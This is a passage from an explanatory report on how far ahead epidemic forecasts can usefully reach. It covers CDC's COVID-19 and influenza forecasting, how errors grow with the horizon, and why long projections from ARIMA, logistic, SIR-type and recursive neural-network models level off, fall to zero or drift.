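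The claim about uncertainty is too strong for horizons of several weeks. The American hub's 95% intervals for deaths contained the actual number 88% of the time at four weeks, so forecasters can estimate uncertainty fairly well at that distance for some outcomes. Bicher and colleagues based their intervals on the size of past errors at each horizon, and this method could in principle work at longer horizons too. But such intervals are reliable only if future errors resemble past ones, and theirs grew much wider only after the October misses. A forecaster working six months ahead would have very few past errors to learn from.

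### The case for longer forecasts

Hospitals use forecasts to arrange extra staff, buy equipment and supplies, and schedule non-urgent operations, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. Some of this takes longer than two weeks. If nobody publishes a longer forecast, planners still have to decide and may assume that current conditions will continue. They might be better off with a very uncertain forecast, as long as the uncertainty is made clear.

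Wide intervals can be useful because planners often care more about bad outcomes than the most likely one. The Austrian teams gave hospital managers upper bounds at several levels of confidence, so managers could decide how many beds to reserve for a given level of risk. The same approach makes sense beyond 21 days if the bounds are reliable.

If keeping a spare ward ready costs €100,000 and lacking it in a surge would cost €1 million, keeping it ready makes financial sense when the chance of needing it is above 10%. A forecast that puts the chance at 20% is a reason to prepare, even though the ward will probably stay empty. If an overconfident forecaster puts the chance at 2%, a hospital manager who relies on that forecast will close the ward. For this decision, a reliable estimate of the risk matters more than an accurate central forecast.

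Intervals that reflect the true uncertainty have been difficult to produce, though, and they can be too wide to help. In early August 2021, the US ensemble predicted between 350,000 and 1.8 million new cases for the week ending 28 August, according to HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021), which warned that even such intervals might not cover the full uncertainty. Reich and colleagues were considering ways to correct the ensemble's intervals using its past errors, but worried that the results would be too wide for real decisions. Lopez and colleagues want forecasts to become more precise as well as more reliable, because widening the intervals adds little information.

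Some longer-range predictions have been useful for purposes other than estimating weekly case counts. Reich and colleagues credit longer projections, which rested on many assumptions, with warning of new summer waves in the United States. Petchey and colleagues cite an influenza study that predicted the timing of an outbreak's peak up to seven weeks ahead. Neither result shows that weekly case counts can be predicted that far ahead, but a planner may not need them.

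### What CDC publishes now

For a time, CDC regularly changed how far ahead it published forecasts from its own version of the hub's ensemble, based on recent performance. In some weeks it might publish case forecasts for only one week ahead, and in others for all four. This uses new evidence quickly, but forecasts do best in quiet periods, so the limit could be at its longest just before a surge.

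CDC stopped publishing COVID-19 death forecasts in March 2023 and continued to publish only forecasts of hospital admissions, up to four weeks ahead. It paused those in May 2024, when the hub that collected the forecasts stopped accepting submissions, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling*.

CDC has since taken over coordinating the hub and now publishes forecasts for the current week and the next two. For COVID-19, these cover hospital admissions and, since February 2026, the percentage of emergency department visits due to the disease. Teams submit admission forecasts for one more week than CDC publishes. CDC focuses on admissions because hospitals report them widely, they are more common than deaths, and hospitals can prepare for a surge.

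The published ranges are still wide. In mid-October 2026 the ensemble predicted about 3,600 COVID-19 admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026). For influenza, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), updated on 4 December, gives a range of 14,200 to 53,300 admissions for the week ending 19 December. That forecast extended two weeks past the current week but three weeks past the latest data, which were for the week ending 28 November. CDC warns that both ensembles may be unreliable at predicting rapid changes.

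For longer periods, CDC publishes a seasonal outlook instead of weekly counts. *Respiratory Disease Season Outlooks* (CDC, 2024) says the outlook uses expert judgement, past data and modelling to describe a range of scenarios for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus). In August 2025, CDC expected the coming season's combined peak in hospital admissions to be within 20% of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had expected. A combined figure can be right because errors for the separate diseases cancel out, but it is then little help to a hospital that needs to know which disease to prepare for.

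## Why do errors grow, and is there a limit no model can pass?

Epidemic forecasts become less accurate further into the future mainly because infections multiply. A small error in the estimated growth rate compounds every day, and the growth rate itself keeps changing in ways that are hard to predict. Researchers have tried to calculate how far ahead any model could forecast, but nobody has found a limit in days that applies to epidemics in general.

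### How a small error compounds

If a place has y₀ new cases today and cases grow at an average rate r per day, it will have y₀e^(rt) new cases after t days. A forecaster who overestimates the growth rate by ε predicts y₀e^((r+ε)t), which is too high by a factor of e^(εt). For example, if cases are growing by about 3% a day and the forecaster thinks it is 5%, ε is about 0.02 per day.

| Horizon | Forecast divided by outcome |
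|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.15 |
| 28 days | 1.75 |
| 90 days | 6 |
| 180 days | 37 |

After a week, the error would be hard to tell from ordinary reporting noise. After six months, the forecast would be useless, even though the growth rate estimate was quite good.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) show in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that the error in the logarithm of the count equals the horizon times the error in the average growth rate. They also point out that overestimating the growth rate produces a larger error in cases than underestimating it by the same amount. If 1,000 cases occur after 28 days, a growth rate that is 0.02 per day too low gives a forecast of 571, and one that is 0.02 too high gives 1,751. Scores in units of cases therefore penalise overestimates of growth more heavily.

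If a user can tolerate an error of a factor of two, the forecast in the table is good enough for ln(2)/0.02, or about 35 days. Halving the error in the growth rate would double that to 70. Chaotic systems such as the weather are less forgiving, because errors in the starting measurements themselves grow exponentially, at a rate λ. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems*, a 2026 survey of electricity research, gives the resulting limit as

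T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

where δ₀ is the starting error and Δ is the largest error the user can accept. With λ at 0.1 per day, halving the starting error buys only seven more days. The basic SIR model is not chaotic, so better estimates of growth should pay off more in epidemics. But this only works while the growth rate stays the same.

### When the growth rate changes

Even a forecaster who knows this week's growth rate exactly does not know next week's. A simple way to represent this is a random walk, in which the weekly growth rate takes a random step every week, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The first step affects growth in all h weeks of the forecast, the next affects h − 1 of them, and the last affects only one. If the steps are e₁, e₂ and so on, the error in the logarithm of the incident count is

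h × e₁ + (h − 1) × e₂ + … + 1 × e_h

The steps are independent, so their variances add up:

variance = s² × (1² + 2² + … + h²) = s² × h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6

The standard deviation is s times the square root of the sum of squares. At four weeks the sum is 30, which gives a standard deviation of 5.5s. At 26 weeks it is 6,201, which gives 79s. The standard deviation is therefore 14 times as large at a horizon 6.5 times as long.

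The next table gives the resulting 95% prediction intervals for normally distributed steps. The lower limit of each interval is the central forecast divided by the factor shown, and the upper limit is the central forecast multiplied by it.

| Horizon | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 weeks | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 13 weeks | 17 | 270 |
| 26 weeks | 2,200 | 5 million |

If s is 0.1, a four-week forecast of 1,000 weekly cases would have an interval of about 340 to 2,900. At 26 weeks, the interval would run from almost zero to 5 billion.

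The errors in the American hub's forecasts grew more slowly than this. They roughly doubled between one week ahead and four, while the random walk alone would make them 5.5 times as large. Reporting noise probably explains part of the difference, because it affects every horizon about equally. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale and s is 0.05, the total error grows by a factor of only 1.6 between one week and four.

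### What saturation changes

In the SIR model, growth slows as susceptible people run out, and this limits how wrong a forecast can be. With a transmission rate (β) of 0.2 per day and a recovery rate (γ) of 0.1 per day, infections at first grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, and the epidemic eventually infects about 80% of the population. Raising β to 0.22 raises the initial growth rate to 0.12 per day and the share eventually infected to about 84%. The same error of 0.02 in the growth rate would multiply an exponential forecast by 37 after 180 days.

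The timing is still uncertain. Infections take 69 days to grow a thousandfold at the lower rate and 58 days at the higher one. A forecast for a particular week while infections are rising can therefore be wrong by a factor of three, even if the forecast of the final total is nearly right.

It is also hard to predict from early data where growth will stop. At the start of an SIR epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − γ, so a model with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 produces almost the same early curve as one with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1. But the first epidemic eventually infects 58% of the population and the second 80%. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2022) examines how hard it is to estimate the model's parameters from noisy data well before the peak.

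In the first year of COVID-19, many waves ended while most people were still susceptible, because restrictions and caution pushed the effective reproduction number below 1. The number rose again when people relaxed. This feedback also keeps counts from growing without limit. Forecast uncertainty stops increasing once the prediction interval covers the whole range of counts the epidemic usually produces. Beyond that horizon, recent data no longer help, and the best forecast is the long-run average with a very wide interval.

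### Chance in small outbreaks

When few people are infected, chance strongly affects whether an outbreak grows or dies out. In a simple model where infections last a random length of time, an outbreak with a reproduction number of 1.5 dies out two times in three if it starts with one case, but less than 2% of the time if it starts with ten. Craft, Beyer and Haydon (2013), in *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak*, note that outbreaks with a basic reproduction number between one and two have a reasonable chance of either fading out early or spreading widely. A forecast made after the first few cases has to allow for both outcomes.

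Outbreaks that are sure to die out are hard to predict too. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* calculates that the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its average unless the reproduction number is below about 0.41, which means infected people are removed at more than 2.41 times the rate at which they infect others. At a reproduction number of 0.5, an outbreak that starts with one case averages two cases in total, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If it starts with 100 cases, the relative uncertainty is a tenth as large. The calculation assumes that the rates are constant and known exactly, and it does not apply to diseases spread by mosquitoes.

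An epidemic's timing can be more predictable than its size. *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (Drake, 2005) cites research on meningitis in which the Harmattan, a seasonal wind, predicted when epidemics would occur but not how large they would be.

Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, argue that forecasters also underestimate the role of chance in larger epidemics, because chance events today affect all later infections. In their simulation of a two-wave epidemic with exactly known parameters, the second wave was smaller on average but more uncertain, because uncertainty from the first carried over into it. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, their pessimistic scenario included an epidemic more than six times as large as the real one.

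That scenario began at the start of the outbreak, when few people were infected. In a forecast from day 60, including chance made the uncertainty only about 1.3 times as large as uncertainty about the transmission rate alone. Penn and colleagues also held transmission constant after day 60, so the forecast left out the changes in growth that the random walk represents. With thousands of cases a week, those changes usually matter much more than chance. Still, better data on individuals would not remove the effect of chance. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Holme and Takaguchi in which predictability fell quickly even when the forecaster knew every individual's state.

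### What case counts hide

Missing a steady share of infections can do little harm to forecasts if the epidemic is large. In *Predictability limit of partially observed systems*, Abeliuk, Huang and colleagues (2020) assume that every infection has the same chance of being recorded. They prove that as this chance falls, the correlation between counts in different weeks also falls, which makes the counts harder to forecast. Under their formula, recording only 10% of infections halves the correlation if infections average 100 a week with a standard deviation of 30, but lowers it by just 1% if they average 10,000 with a standard deviation of 3,000.

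Abeliuk and colleagues also deleted cases at random from American records of eight diseases, which made the series less predictable. They argue that outside signals such as internet searches cannot fully make up for the loss. For influenza, though, deleting cases barely changed the correlation between searches and recorded cases, because flu counts vary so much relative to their average.

A change in the share of infections detected makes forecasts worse. If expanded testing doubles that share over four weeks, the daily growth rate of recorded cases is 0.025 higher than that of infections during those weeks. This difference is larger than the error of 0.02 that ruined the six-month forecast above.

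Total counts can also hide a new variant. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 cases a day, 990 from an old variant declining by 0.03 per day and ten from a new variant growing by 0.07 per day.

| Day | Actual cases | Forecast from the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 28 | 498 | 432 |
| 60 | 830 | 165 |
| 90 | 5,512 | 67 |

The four-week forecast is only 13% too low, but the 90-day forecast is too low by a factor of 82. Laboratories could have found the new variant and measured its growth by day 0 if they had genetically sequenced enough samples. If the variant had first appeared on day 30, no data available on day 0 could have shown it.

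### Policy, behaviour and the forecast itself

Restrictions change the growth rate on a date that politicians choose. *What models can and cannot tell us about COVID 19* notes that a very small change in the strength of interventions could separate exponential growth from exponential decay. If each round of infection takes five days, a reproduction number of 1.05 multiplies cases by 2.4 over 90 days, and one of 0.95 reduces them by 60%. No forecaster can estimate the effect of a new restriction precisely enough in advance to tell these two cases apart.

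People also respond to the epidemic without being told to. They become more careful as deaths rise, which reduces transmission, then relax as deaths fall, and another wave begins. Bozzuto and Ives (2023), in *Differences in COVID-19 cyclicity and predictability among U.S. counties and states*, simulated this by making transmission fall when deaths had been high two weeks earlier. This response can make an epidemic more predictable because it produces fairly regular waves. But anyone modeling it has to estimate how strongly and quickly people will react, and both can change.

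Epidemic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can change what they predict. Austria's forecast of intensive-care occupancy in October 2020, for example, helped the health minister make the case for a lockdown. A forecaster who knows how people will respond can sometimes allow for it. Suppose 10,000 people would need hospital care if nobody published a forecast, and every 1,000 predicted admissions make people cautious enough to prevent 300. A forecast of 7,692 admissions would then be correct, because it would prevent about 2,308.

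An all-or-nothing response to a forecast can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose a government imposes a lockdown whenever forecasters predict that COVID-19 patients will fill more than 33% of intensive-care beds, and the share would reach 25% with a lockdown and 40% without one. Any forecast above 33% triggers the lockdown and turns out too high, while any other forecast leaves the country open and turns out too low. Two scenario projections, one with the lockdown and one without, would still be useful.

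### Can anyone forecast the turning point?

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that nobody can forecast precisely when a growing epidemic will peak. They added a confined group to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. At first infections grow at the rate β − γ, where γ here covers both recovery and death. As more people enter confinement, the growth rate falls towards

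β × p/(p + q) − γ

If this is negative, the epidemic peaks, and if it is positive, infections keep growing exponentially, but more slowly. The curve bends the same way at first in both cases, so a slowdown does not prove that a peak is coming.

Near the threshold between the two outcomes, small changes in the parameters can greatly shift the date of the peak. The table applies the paper's formula for the peak to values from one of its simulations (β = 0.425, q = 0.062 and γ = 0.021 per day), changing only the rate at which people leave confinement.

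| People leaving confinement per day | Peak after the lockdown begins |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 days |
| 0.2% | 62 days |
| 0.3% | 87 days |
| 0.35% | Never |

"Never" does not account for the eventual shortage of susceptible people. Distinguishing the last two rows would require a more accurate measurement of how many people leave confinement than any real survey could provide.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. The model matched the past data well, and gave a 26% chance that active cases would peak under the existing restrictions and a 74% chance that they would keep growing. The next day, Spain extended the lockdown to all non-essential businesses. Active cases peaked around 18 April.

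The outcome doesn't show whether 26% was a good estimate, because an event with a 26% chance happens fairly often and nobody knows whether the peak would have come without the stricter lockdown. There are reasons to think the estimate was too low. The model has no delay between infection and a positive test, so its estimate left out effects of the lockdown that had not yet appeared in the data. It also relied on active cases, which depend on the poorly recorded number of recoveries. The simulation's γ, taken from the Spanish fit, implies that people stayed infected for 48 days on average, much longer than they are usually infectious. Active cases also peak later than new cases, because they keep rising until daily recoveries and deaths together match new cases.

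They also claim that perfect data would not solve the problem. They generated error-free data from the model, with parameters that implied continued growth, and fitted the model to the growing phase. The possible futures still diverged, and the fit gave a 3% chance that the epidemic would come under control. But that left a 97% chance for the correct outcome, a much clearer result than fitting the real data produced. The remaining uncertainty comes partly from the fitting method, which allowed for random errors even though the data had none. Better data would therefore help, at least when the model is right. In a real epidemic, the model is never exactly right, and restrictions change.

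The end of the epidemic was not much easier to predict after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the model's estimates of when active cases in Spain would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October. By then Spain was in its second wave, which the model could not predict.

Other outbreaks give mixed support to the argument. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports that during Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, a growth-curve method could detect three turning points only 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika epidemic settled only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But seasonal knowledge can supply information that the case counts lack. Mosquitoes become scarce there from May, which suggested that the turning point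 would come before then.

Shanghai's Omicron outbreak also provides an apparent counterexample. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports that a forecast completed on 10 April correctly put the turning point on 13 April. That was only three days ahead, during a strict lockdown, and one success is little evidence of how often such forecasts fail. Castro and colleagues are right that case counts alone cannot determine the date of a distant peak when the epidemic is close to the threshold. Their argument does not rule out short-range successes or probabilistic forecasts, which they recommend.

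### Measures of predictability

Some researchers have tried to measure how predictable an epidemic is without choosing a forecasting model. Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, used permutation entropy, which measures how varied the ups and downs in a series are. To calculate it, they split the series into short runs and noted the order of the values in each. Three weekly counts, for example, can come in six orders, such as low, middle, high. If p is the share of runs with a given order, the entropy is

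H = −(the sum over all orders of p × log p)

which they divide by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. Their measure of predictability is 1 − H. A series that only rises scores 1, and pure noise scores close to 0.

They applied this to weekly data on nine diseases in US states, including measles, influenza and whooping cough. Predictability fell as they included more weeks, but over the length of a single outbreak it was often fairly high. One likely reason for the decline is that transmission changes over the years. In Texas, for example, measles became less predictable by this measure after vaccination began.

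The finding that single outbreaks are "often predictable" does not establish how far ahead they can be forecast. The number of weeks in the analysis is the length of the data series, so a high score over 50 weeks does not mean that anyone could forecast 50 weeks ahead. The score also ignores the size of changes, so counts of 10, 11 and 12 have the same pattern as counts of 10, 100 and 1,000. Scarpino and Petri did not test whether diseases with higher scores had more accurate forecasts.

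White and León did make that comparison, using spectral entropy, a different measure that treats a series as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. If a few frequencies dominate, the series has a regular pattern that a forecaster might use. Their score is 0% for pure noise and 100% for a perfect wave. California's influenza seasons ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18.

For COVID-19 admissions in 2022–23, scores ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the United States. As the score rose across that range, the ensemble's relative error, measured by the WIS on log-transformed counts, fell from 26% to 14%. The ensemble's advantage over the baseline also grew with the score for both COVID-19 and influenza in both seasons studied. White and León write that the baseline's performance had no such relationship with the score. Their regressions partly contradict this, since the baseline's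 absolute error fell significantly as the score rose in three of the four combinations of disease and season. Some series may therefore be easier for every method to forecast.

This score does not give a horizon either, because it is a single number for the whole season, regardless of how far ahead the forecast looks. It also changes with how the data are prepared. Switching from daily to weekly reporting lowered it, and smoothing over longer periods raised it, although neither changes the epidemic. White and León calculated it from complete seasons, which a forecaster does not have partway through a season.

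### Limits that depend on the horizon

A measure that can be calculated separately for each horizon comes closer to answering the question. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, uses mutual information, which is the amount by which the available data reduce uncertainty about a future value:

F(h) = H(future value) − H(future value, given the data)

H is again entropy, and h is the horizon. F(h) is the largest improvement in expected logarithmic score that any method can get from those data, compared with a forecast that ignores them. If F(h) is close to zero, a more complicated model cannot help. F(h) doesn't always fall as the horizon grows, because a seasonal disease may be more predictable 12 months ahead than eight.

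The limit is specific to the data used, and adding sequencing results or mosquito counts can raise it. Catt's mathematics does not give this limit in days for any epidemic. Estimating it would require many comparable examples of earlier data and what followed, and a new pandemic provides very few.

Bozzuto and Ives calculated a limit in weeks for COVID-19. They estimated weekly growth rates from deaths in the 100 most populous US counties and in 49 states (counting the District of Columbia) between May 2020 and February 2021, then fitted a time-series model. They compared the uncertainty of a forecast at each horizon with the long-run variation in the growth rate, and counted the growth rate as unpredictable once a forecast could explain less than 25% of that variation. This happened within nine weeks for half of the counties and within eight weeks for half of the states.

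Four weeks ahead, the best possible forecast could explain about 92% of the variation in El Paso County, Texas, but only 6% in New York City. Places with severe first outbreaks tended to be less predictable later. Bozzuto and Ives suggest that people there remained cautious, which prevented the regular waves that make forecasting easier. They did not measure caution directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

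One study found that only 10% of counties and 5% of states had a whole wave that was predictable, and contrasted this with Scarpino and Petri's results. Both findings can be true, since an outbreak can follow an orderly pattern and still be hard to forecast from its beginning.

Nine weeks is probably too optimistic for a working forecaster. At the 25% threshold, the best possible prediction interval for the growth rate is only 13% narrower than one that ignores all recent data. Bozzuto and Ives also used later data to estimate each week's growth rate, which nobody can do in real time. Their 40 weeks of data covered fewer than two average waves and ended before widespread vaccination and the Delta and Omicron variants.

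Bozzuto and Ives calculated their limit from past deaths alone, so a model with other information could do better. If sequencing showed a faster-growing variant spreading, for instance, a forecaster could predict a rise in deaths before there was any sign of it in the death counts. Their argument that the limit should in principle apply to every forecasting model therefore goes too far.

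## Why do long projections flatten, fall to zero or drift away?

Far enough ahead, recent data are no longer informative, and a forecast depends mostly on the type of equation the forecaster chose. So models that match the past equally well can produce forecasts that level off, fall to zero or rise in a straight line.

Agapiou, Anastasiou and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling of Covid-19 Pandemic in Cyprus*, divided the daily cases of the first wave into segments and based projections on the last one. Each segment was a sloping line in one version and a flat line in the other. If extended for a year, the sloping line would keep rising or falling at the same rate, and the flat line would never change. They used these methods for the short term and compartment models for longer projections, but the structure of a compartment model also determines how a long projection ends.

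### Models that return to an average

A stationary autoregression assumes that counts vary around a fixed average, μ. In the simplest version, a fraction φ of this week's deviation from the average remains next week. The forecast h weeks ahead is

μ + φ^h × (latest count − μ)

Suppose the average is 2,000 weekly cases, the latest count is 10,000 and φ is 0.9.

| Horizon | Share of the deviation that remains | Forecast |
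|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 66% | 7,249 |
| 26 weeks | 6% | 2,517 |
| 52 weeks | 0.4% | 2,033 |

If the latest count had been 500, the 52-week forecast would have been 1,994. A year-ahead forecast made at the peak of a wave is therefore almost the same as one made in a lull.

*ARIMA models*, a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, describes a stationary series as having "no patterns predictable in the long-term". Forecasting a return to the average makes sense for a disease that has circulated at similar levels for decades. In a new epidemic, that average reflects only the months the forecaster happens to have data for.

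The prediction interval also stops widening. With φ at 0.9, it levels off at 2.3 times its one-week width and has nearly reached that limit by week 26. If the data contain only small waves, the interval will be too narrow to include a large one at any horizon.

Models designed for counts can behave the same way. Agapiou and colleagues fitted one in which the logarithm of the expected number of cases depends on its own previous value, with weight a, and on the logarithm of the previous day's count, with weight b. If a + b is between 0 and 1, the forecast returns to a fixed level, and a + b acts roughly like φ.

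### Models that drift

Many ARIMA models predict the change in a series instead of its level, which is called differencing. Differencing twice means predicting the change in the change. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* lists how the long-term forecasts behave with and without a constant in the equation. The last column of the table adds what each behavior means for new cases if the series is a cumulative count.

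| Differencing | Constant | Long-run forecast of the series | Implied new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Zero | Negative until the total reaches zero |
| None | Yes | Average of the data | Negative if the total is above its average |
| Once | No | Flat, at a level set by the last few values | None |
| Once | Yes | Straight line with the average past slope | Their average over the fitting period |
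| Twice | No | Straight line set by the last few values | Close to their latest level |
| Twice | Yes | Quadratic curve | Rising or falling steadily for ever |

A forecaster who differences cumulative cases once and includes a constant is predicting that new cases will settle at their past average. On a graph of cumulative cases, this forecast is a smooth rising line that can look convincing for a long time.

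R software can automatically select whether to include a constant, using a score that weighs fit against complexity. A few more weeks of data could change that choice and turn a flat year-ahead forecast into a sloping one. The automatic procedure never combines a constant with two rounds of differencing, because that would produce a quadratic trend, which is "particularly dangerous when forecasting".

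Straight-line forecasts can also pass natural limits. If weekly cases stand at 1,000 and are falling by 50 a week, the forecast reaches zero after 20 weeks and minus 1,600 after a year. Fitting the line to the logarithm of cases prevents negative counts, but the forecast then grows or decays exponentially.

Some models let the latest trend fade. Lecture notes from the University of Leicester derive the forecast for one that differences the series once and predicts that each change will be φ times the one before. It levels off at

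latest count + φ/(1 − φ) × latest change

Suppose weekly cases have just risen from 1,000 to 1,200. If φ is 0.5, the forecast for next week is 1,300 and cases eventually level off at 1,400. If φ is 0.9, the forecast for next week is 1,380 and cases level off at 3,000. The one-week forecasts differ by only 6%, so it would be hard to tell from a few weeks of noisy data which plateau is more likely.

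In *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data*, Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021) also damped the trends in their forecasts, which extended only seven days ahead. They found that many long-range forecasts from other groups were much less reliable than the intervals published with them implied.

Prophet, a forecasting tool presented in Facebook's *Prophet forecasting at scale* (2017), has a linear version that fits straight lines joined at dates chosen from the data. The forecast extends the last line. By default, Prophet allows the slope to change only in the first 80% of the data. With 300 days of data, the final slope is fitted to at least the last 60 days, so if the epidemic turned two weeks ago, the trend may still point the wrong way.

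Prophet calculates its intervals by simulating future changes in the trend. The simulated changes widen the interval, but they are equally likely to go up or down, so the central trend stays straight. Facebook explains that Prophet can also add weekly and yearly patterns. A yearly pattern fitted to a single year of an epidemic would repeat that year's waves on the same dates every year.

### Curves that have to level off

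The logistic curve for cumulative cases after t days is

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the plateau, r is the initial growth rate and m is the day on which new cases peak. The curve approaches K and projected new cases approach zero, regardless of how the epidemic develops.

Early data contain little information about the plateau, K. The curve implies rC(1 − C/K) new cases a day. With r at 0.1 and 5,000 cases so far, that is 475 a day if the plateau is 100,000 and 488 if it is 200,000. Ordinary reporting noise would hide the difference. Once new cases peak, the curve implies a definite plateau, which is twice the total at the peak. But this assumes that the wave will fall as quickly as it rose and that no other wave will follow.

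The Richards curve adds a parameter that allows an uneven rise and fall, but it still has a plateau. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* fitted one to US cases in spring 2020 and estimated a final total of 1,760,569. US cases passed that total around the end of May. The study also estimated "flat time points", the dates by which the curve would nearly level off, which ranged from 30 May to 15 October depending on how strictly "nearly" is defined. Every Richards curve has such dates, so calculating them is not evidence that the epidemic will end.

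Adding a second or third logistic curve for later waves improves the fit to past data, but the projection still plateaus at the end of the last wave. Prophet also has a logistic version, in which users can enter the upper limit.

### Compartment models that burn out or settle down

In the SIR model, people who recover stay recovered. Their total grows by γI a day, where γ is the recovery rate and I is the number of infected people. Since this total cannot exceed the population, I must eventually fall to zero. *A Low-Dimensional SIR Model for Epidemic Propagation in a Network* (2026) proves that infections also die out in its version of the model, which adds a network of contacts.

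The share of people eventually infected, z, follows from the same equations. Dividing the equation for susceptible people by the one for recovered people removes time from the problem, as *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) shows. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the result is

1 − z = e^(−R₀z)

where R₀ is the basic reproduction number, β/γ. The left side is the share of people who escape infection. The right side is the chance that a person escapes when a share z of the population gets infected. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) notes that R₀ fully determines the answer. Once the forecaster has estimated it from a few weeks of data, the model has no way for behaviour or a variant to alter the final total.

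With β at 0.2 and γ at 0.1 per day, the number of infected people halves about every 12 days near the end of the epidemic. At that rate, it falls from a thousand to below one in under four months, so a projection of several hundred days will usually end at zero.

In the same model, infections can also fall to zero before many people have caught the disease. Suppose a forecaster fits the model during a lockdown, when β has dropped to 0.08 and nearly everyone is still susceptible. Projected infections then fall by 2% a day and are 400 times lower after 300 days. If the forecaster had fitted the model a few weeks earlier, before the lockdown, it would have predicted that 80% of the population would catch the disease. The projections differ this much because each holds β constant at its value when the model was fitted.

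Forecasters often also estimate how many people were susceptible at the start, which can make an SIR model behave much like a logistic curve. Calafiore and colleagues did this because the number affects both the height and the date of the peak, and part of the population might be immune or otherwise unaffected. Their best fit for Italy made 12.4% of the population susceptible, with regional estimates from 5% in Veneto to 35% in Molise. With a population of 60 million and 63 infections per detected case, the Italian model could not project more than about 118,000 detected infections. Italy's reported cases passed that number in early April 2020, within days of the last data they used.

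Other models let the reproduction number vary but still need a future value for it. The software package *epidemia* (Scott, Gandy and colleagues, 2021) calculates new infections as the current reproduction number times a weighted sum of past infections. The reproduction number can follow a random walk, which keeps its central forecast near the latest value. A long projection then keeps growing if that value is slightly above 1 and dies out if it is slightly below.

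Scott and colleagues write that traditional statistical methods often give unrealistic long-term forecasts because they ignore the shrinking number of susceptible people. Their package can adjust for this, which keeps projected infections from exceeding the population, but the adjustment does not account for future restrictions or variants.

Infections need not fall to zero if immunity wears off. The SIRS model returns recovered people to the susceptible group at a rate δ, so immunity lasts 1/δ on average. Marenduzzo, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillation in the SIRS model*, give the share of people infected in the long run as

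(R₀ − 1) / (R₀ × (1 + γ/δ))

If R₀ is 2, infections last ten days and immunity lasts 200 days, then in the long run 2.4% of the population is infected at any time, or 1.2% if immunity lasts 400 days. In the first few months of a new disease, nobody can measure how long immunity lasts, so the forecaster has to assume the long-run level or take it from a similar disease.

The SIRS model can approach this steady level through a series of shrinking waves. In the 200-day example, the model's equations imply that waves near the steady level come about 290 days apart, each roughly a quarter the size of the one before. The SEIRS model, which adds waning immunity to the SEIR model, can also settle through shrinking waves, according to the Institute for Disease Modeling.

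Small changes to the model can keep the waves going. The standard version assumes that people lose immunity at a constant rate, however long ago they recovered. *How oscillations in SIRS epidemic models are affected by the distribution* (2024) notes that modified versions can produce lasting waves, typically when they include time delays. Marenduzzo and colleagues got lasting waves by adding random noise to the rates. The size of the next outbreak was highly sensitive to the noise, so the model could predict that waves would continue but not how large each would be.

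Omicron cases in the United Kingdom went through eight waves about ten weeks apart before official records stopped in 2023, and they knew of no detailed model that had predicted this. They argue that such waves can be explained without new variants or behaviour. Their model shows that waves can arise without either, but this is weak evidence that neither contributed to the British ones.

### Recursive forecasts

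Many neural networks predict one step at a time. To look further ahead, the forecaster adds the first prediction to the data, uses it to predict the second step, and so on. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) warns that this works especially badly once the horizon exceeds the number of past values the model uses, because every input is then a forecast. If a network uses the last 14 days of cases to make a 300-day projection, the 286 predictions from day 15 onward have only earlier predictions as inputs.

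As the calculation repeats many times, the forecast settles at a level of cases if the network has learned that this level leads to the same level again and that nearby levels move closer to it. A network that overcorrects may alternate between high and low values or go through a longer cycle. If a network enlarges each small deviation, the forecast moves away from realistic values until something in the network limits it.

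A formula in *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026), a study of cement plants, helps to explain the difference. If J is the amount by which the next prediction changes when its input changes by one unit, and J stays constant, then

error at step k ≈ e_k + J × e_(k−1) + J² × e_(k−2) + … + J^(k−1) × e₁

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the new errors at each step. If every new error is 1 and J is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10. If J is 1.1, it reaches 164 after 30 steps. The study treats the formula as showing that errors grow with repetition, but this growth has a limit when J is below 1.

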